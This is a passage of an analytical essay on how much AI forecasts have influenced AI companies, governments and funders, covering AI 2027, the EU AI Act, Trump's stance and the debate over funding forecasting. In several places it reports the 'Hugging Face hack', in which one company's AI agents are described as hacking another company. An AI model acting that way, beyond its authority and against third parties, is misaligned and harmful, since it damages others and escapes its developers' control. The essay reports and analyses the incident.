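The share price doesn't settle the matter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the six-week delay evidently didn't frighten investors. But Tech Trenches acknowledges that funds tracking the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock that day. The offering was also over by then, so the November essay can't have helped to sell it, although the September one could have. And because a false statement in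 a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something.

A company can also believe a forecast and profit from announcing it. The marketing explanation is strongest for steps that are easy to take and that nobody can check, and weaker for moving more than a hundred engineers away from the work that produces new models. METR's staff inside Anthropic could help verify the delay by confirming when the company planned to start training and when it does. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January, and Anthropic will have to decide while its rivals are free to release newer models.

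## What forecasts have changed in government and funding

Governments can impose a slowdown, such as the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, on companies that would not choose one. A forecast that persuades officials could therefore do more than one that persuades a single company. Officials read AI forecasts, but there is much less evidence that they act on them.

### Four degrees of influence

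A forecast can influence a government or a funder to different degrees.

| | What would show it |
|---|---|
| **Being read** | An official mentions the forecast |
| **Being cited** | An official report or a grant announcement uses it as support |
| **Shaping a rule** | A law or policy relies on the forecast, or requires people to make one |
| **Changing what is done** | Someone acts differently from how they would have acted without it |

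A forecast makes a difference to AI only if somebody eventually acts on it. As with the AI companies, this is the hardest thing to establish. A famous reader doesn't prove that a forecast worked, though its admirers often assume so.

### The vice president reads AI 2027

AI 2027 is one of the most widely read AI forecasts. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* cites the forecasters' count of almost a million visitors to their website and 166,000 viewers of one interview. The critic had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to examine the code behind it because the scenario kept spreading.

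The American vice president, JD Vance, read it and mentioned it in an interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if China didn't pause too, Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Some people in AI safety thought this showed the scenario had failed. Vance had apparently learned from it that America must not fall behind, the opposite of its intended lesson. In both of the scenario's endings China keeps racing, and humanity survives only in the one where America slows down. But the arms race takes up so much of the story that a reader can easily miss this difference between the endings.

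Others were delighted that a vice president hadn't dismissed a pause outright. This is the fairer reading of what Vance said, but it doesn't show that AI 2027 changed any policy. American officials had talked about beating China in new technologies for over a decade, so he didn't need to get that idea from the scenario. In September 2026 Vance still sounded more cautious than the president. According to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he told Americans not to be afraid of AI but acknowledged its risks. AI 2027 may have contributed to his caution, or he may have been cautious anyway.

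Citations of forecasts are easier to count than the decisions forecasts have changed. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, says in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"* that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports by the think tank RAND all cite the institute's work. The institute has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and other agencies. A citation shows that a writer found a forecast useful for making a point, but the writer might have made the same point without it.

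### Forecasts in European rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold relies on a rough forecast that models trained with more computing power will be more dangerous. It also goes out of date as more models pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ operations by April 2025, and two had passed 10²⁶.

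The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, it increases tenfold in about 18 months. If the European Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the new threshold would cover as many models after that time as the old one does now.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may influence what other countries expect of AI companies. The independent experts who drafted that chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

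*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the companies that sign it to make forecasts. Each company must divide a risk into tiers and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its models has already reached. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but the company must explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is. METR (2025) wrote a sample document to help companies comply, which includes a section for these estimates.

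This is a sensible use of forecasting because safeguards take time to build. But a company that gives a late date makes its safeguards look less urgent, and it knows more about its plans than any regulator does. The duty to add safeguards also depends on the tier a model reaches, not on the company's forecast date. Someone at the EU's AI Office therefore needs to compare the estimates with what is happening elsewhere. The drafters complained that this was nobody's job because the staff constantly had urgent deadlines, and they recommended a special unit to follow the latest AI research.

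Forecasts evidently shaped the code, which came out a year before the Hugging Face hack. But an earlier event, the success of ChatGPT from late 2022, had also helped prepare the way for it by making general-purpose models much harder for lawmakers to ignore. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, contained almost nothing about them.

### Trump rejects a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei published a forecast that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face hack. Neither the forecast nor the hack persuaded President Trump to slow AI down. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that, the day after Amodei published his forecast, Trump said "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen. A day later, he said that all the country needed was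 a "smart president", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

Trump rejected Amodei's prediction about AI, but he was relying on a forecast too. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his wish to stay ahead of China. His position assumes that China would keep developing AI if America slowed down, and that being second would be worse than the dangers Amodei described.

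He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former adviser, suspected instead that the rules would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Sacks said companies worried about their models didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands* reports a similar argument from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. But this argument doesn't address Amodei's complaint that one company can't do enough alone while its rivals keep going.

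The hack had more effect outside the White House. In a ChinaTalk conversation with Schneider and Nathan Lambert that September, Jasmine Sun said that many journalists had treated warnings about AI as speculation until one company's agents hacked another company. She was describing people she had talked to, and admitted that newspaper editors aren't typical Americans. The public was also already angry about data centres. Lambert thought that repeated talk of extinction had helped to alarm people too, but objected that extinction is a very big jump from what the agents did.

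Sun is probably right that the event mattered more than any forecast, but the forecasts helped people understand it. If nobody had warned that AI agents might escape their developers' control, the hack might have looked like another security failure at a technology company. An event can also make people believe a forecast they had ignored.

### Talks, bills and a British proposal

The American government has since shifted its position slightly. Later in September it announced a regular dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel deals with the kind of incident that had just happened, but a dialogue about superintelligence makes sense only if one expects such systems to exist. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave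 no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being told to. The Hugging Face hack closely fits that description. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, a response to where AI seems to be heading.

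Most of that draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have started in June 2028, nine months after the end of the period in Amodei's forecast. Anyone who wrote the draft because of that forecast should have wanted a much earlier start, though a new regulator needs time to hire staff.

The clearest appeal to a forecast came from Britain. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin improving itself without human direction. He called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control, and said Britain would seek such an agreement when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The hack alone doesn't explain his warning, which was about something that hadn't happened yet. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI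 law.

None of these steps has yet changed what AI companies have to do. The bills aren't law, and the talks with China and the British proposal have produced only general statements.

### Why policy work ignored the forecasts

Governments may ignore forecasts because nobody tells them how to respond. In the essay *Powerless Predictions* (spring 2025), Leicht compares AI forecasters to Laocoön, the priest whose warning about the wooden horse the Trojans ignored. Leicht thinks the forecasters were roughly right about AI, but that even the policy organisations closest to them took little notice.

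Leicht describes a pipeline that runs from forecasts through political strategy to lobbying for particular laws. Many people make forecasts and many lobby, but almost nobody works on the strategy, deciding what a forecast implies about which laws to seek, when and with whose help. Some policy workers told Leicht that they do this in private. He doubts it, because their campaigns would then have fitted the forecasts better, and because safety advocates have rarely hesitated to publish sensitive plans. He gives four examples from 2023 and 2024.

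| What safety advocates failed to expect | What Leicht says followed |
|---|---|
| **AI's growing economic value would change governments' priorities** | The international safety summits failed, largely because of France |
| **AI policy would become a party issue** | Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI |
| **Computing power would become a less precise measure of danger** | This contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill |
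| **Companies had their own reasons to prevent misuse** | Advocates exaggerated the harm AI would soon do and lost credibility |

These examples don't support the argument equally well. A forecast of AI capabilities could have helped people anticipate the third problem, but not the harm to a safety institute after an election. Leicht replies that anyone who expected AI to become politically important should have expected politicians to fight over it. That is easier to see afterwards, and Leicht doesn't list the political changes that advocates did foresee.

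Leicht argues that AI changes too fast for policy work to rely on reacting to events, although many policy professionals think an hour of reacting achieves more than ten hours of preparation. A proposal can become obsolete in the time it takes to write, and economic and military interests block most safety laws except during short periods after a shock, which Leicht calls policy windows. Politicians have few fixed opinions about AI, so a shock can change their positions more than it would on older issues, but an organisation that starts work only after the shock will probably be too late.

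Leicht therefore wants each organisation to bet on one specific forecast. If it expects job losses to be the first great shock, it should form alliances with unions, hire people who understand labour policy and draft suitable laws in advance. It will then have credibility on the subject when the opportunity to act comes. If something else happens first, the organisation may become almost irrelevant, but others will have prepared for that.

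A simple example shows when this works. Suppose there are five organisations, and five issues are equally likely to open the next policy window. An organisation that prepares for all five issues has a 10% chance of getting a good law passed, whichever issue comes up. An organisation that prepares for only one has a 60% chance if that issue comes up, and no chance otherwise. Assume also that the organisations succeed or fail independently.

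| | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| **All five prepare for everything** | 41% |
| **Each bets on a different issue** | 60% |
| **All five bet on the same issue** | 20% |

Betting helps only if the organisations bet on different issues. A famous forecast could lead them all to choose the same one, which in this example is worse than ignoring forecasts. Leicht recognises this danger and hopes funders and some coordination will prevent it.

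The Hugging Face hack partly tested the theory. The AI Futures Project had specialised in AI that escapes human control, and it published its plan for a slowdown in the same month the hack became public. It was about as well prepared as an organisation could be, but Trump still rejected a slowdown. Preparation may have helped with the bills pending in Congress, however.

### When forecasters change their dates

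A policy based on a forecast can lose support when the forecaster revises the forecast. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, pushed back his expected dates for advanced AI by several years. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, was furious and felt misled.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, went further and claimed that America had built its whole AI policy, and much of its economy, around a forecast with no sound analysis behind it. This contradicts Leicht, who thinks that forecasts hardly affected policy. Marcus's main evidence is that officials in Washington repeated many of the scenario's talking points. But Trump repealed Biden's order and announced the Stargate data centres before AI 2027 came out, so the scenario can't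 have influenced either decision, though a general belief that AGI was near may well have.

The revision also turned out to be a poor reason to stop worrying, because Kokotajlo's baseline forecast was back to 2027 by November 2026. Krishnan had left the White House by then. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that he planned to leave at the end of June and gave no reason.

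These forecasts change easily because they depend on quantities that nobody can measure well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple model for predicting when AI could replace human programmers. The model assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's best estimate of u was 2, but he thought it could be as low as 1.04, a figure from a METR study that METR considered too low. The corresponding values of u − 1, 1 and 0.04, differ by a factor of 25, or about 4.6 doublings. If u − 1 doubled every six months, this uncertainty about the current value of u would move the predicted date by more than two years.

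Good forecasters should change their forecasts when they get new evidence. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. Whichever happens, the 50% was reasonable when they gave it. If officials treat every revision as an admission of error, they give forecasters a reason to ignore new evidence.

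However, the anger does real harm. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2026 essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, its author feared that safety advocates would look like the boy who cried wolf when AI 2027's most extreme predictions failed. One of the scenario's authors was "quite worried" about this too, but had found most readers fair so far. He expected many people would still give the scenario some credit if AI replaced most researchers at the leading company in 2030 instead of 2027. He also made another extreme forecast that may test readers' goodwill, giving a chance of about a third that a robot economy would occupy at least a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032.

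Governments can tie rules to capability thresholds, as AI companies do, instead of to dates. They then don't have to repeal the rules when forecasts change.

### Whether forecasting deserves its funding

Most of the money for AI forecasting outside companies comes from philanthropists, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. Its author, who was the top-ranked trader on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million and thousands of years of people's time on forecasting. For comparison, he points to charities that have saved about 200,000 people from malaria and freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages. He knows of no similar case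 where a forecast clearly led to a better decision.

He compares forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems to solve with it. He argues that if forecasts were useful, funders would pay teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to websites and software. He suspects that forecasting survives because it is fun and feels productive, as when someone corrects a market's estimate from 57% to 53%, even if nobody will use either number.

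In his reply, Rosenberg says that the Forecasting Research Institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but most of the details are confidential. The best public example concerns Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and Coefficient Giving told the institute that this was one reason it decided to fund better tests. Its public announcement cites the tournament.

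The forecast seems to have led Coefficient Giving to fund new tests, though it might have done so anyway, since nearly everyone in AI could see that the existing tests were becoming too easy for the models. Rosenberg also admits that forecasting's influence falls far short of what he once hoped, and he now wants to identify the individuals who best predict AI capabilities.

One reader pointed out that Rosenberg's reply would be almost empty without its AI examples, so forecasting should have to compete with other AI safety projects for money. Another suspected that the institute's advice had made companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters think extinction so unlikely. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly been about biological and hacking risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree. Forecasts' influence on decisions is not enough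 to justify the funding, because they can also make decisions worse.

Other commenters in the *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* discussion defended particular uses. One said that forecasts about how hard it is to grow meat in laboratories had moved millions of dollars to campaigns for better treatment of farm animals, although someone else doubted those forecasts were right. An employee of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thought that no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, and that paying for more precision is therefore a waste. But people he interviewed before a grant to a security think tank valued the process of forecasting because it makes colleagues ask precise questions and discover where they disagree.

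Forecasts cost little compared with what funders spend on AI. Suppose a funder has $500 million for AI safety and spends $16 million on forecasts. To make up for the expense, the remaining $484 million has to do about 3.3% more good than it would have done without them. Forecasts can easily achieve this if they sometimes move money from a bad project to a good one, but they can't if the funder would have made the same grants anyway.

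According to one commenter, Coefficient Giving granted $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025. It has since closed the fund but can still pay for forecasting through its other programmes. The commenter expected those programmes to judge forecasting by the same standards as their other grants, which was one of the critics' main suggestions.

### Predicting AI or making it safe

An older objection is that forecasting takes talented people away from making AI safe. In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One critic replied that somebody could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer. Finding a cheap way to make AI safe, however, would also change the forecast.

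The critic supported this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for how much faster a whole task gets when you speed up one part of it. If forecasting is 10% of the work of making AI safe, doing it instantly still leaves the other 90%, so the whole job gets only about 1.11 times as fast (1 / 0.9). The critic also expected forecasters to run out of useful questions before researchers run out of ideas.

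Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a task leaves the other parts unchanged, but forecasts can change which research people do. In the earlier example of two possible threats, a perfect forecast doubled the value of the same preparation. One reader made a similar point about the prize, saying that if the winning entry convinced the Future Fund that AI was extremely dangerous, the fund might move nearly all its money to AI safety.

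Even so, the critic was right about many individual researchers. A good engineer who already knows which safety problem to work on would gain little from a better estimate of when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project itself treats some forecasting as a low priority. One of its researchers spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 forecasting survey and considered that a borderline use of time. He runs the survey mainly to show people how fast AI is progressing and to find out who predicts that progress well, not to guide specific decisions.

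### Forecasting inside governments

American intelligence agencies tested forecasting for much longer than any AI funder has. From 2011 to 2015, their research agency ran tournaments on forecasting world events, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters. The agencies also ran an internal prediction market for about ten years, until 2020, where analysts with access to secret information could trade. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz later studied why analysts and their managers never made the market part of ordinary intelligence work despite its accuracy, and found that the main obstacles were bureaucratic.

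People who sell or promote forecasts to governments describe similar problems. An economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects researchers' forecasts of experimental results, wrote in reply to the 2026 essay that most institutions interested in forecasts will never do anything substantial with them. The head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting company, was more hopeful. He said his team was advising a British minister on a central policy, and that funders had neglected such direct work with officials in favour of tournaments and research.

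The economist knew of no randomised trial that tested whether forecasts change decisions, and was planning one. In such a trial, researchers could give forecasts to some officials but not to others who face similar choices, then compare their decisions.
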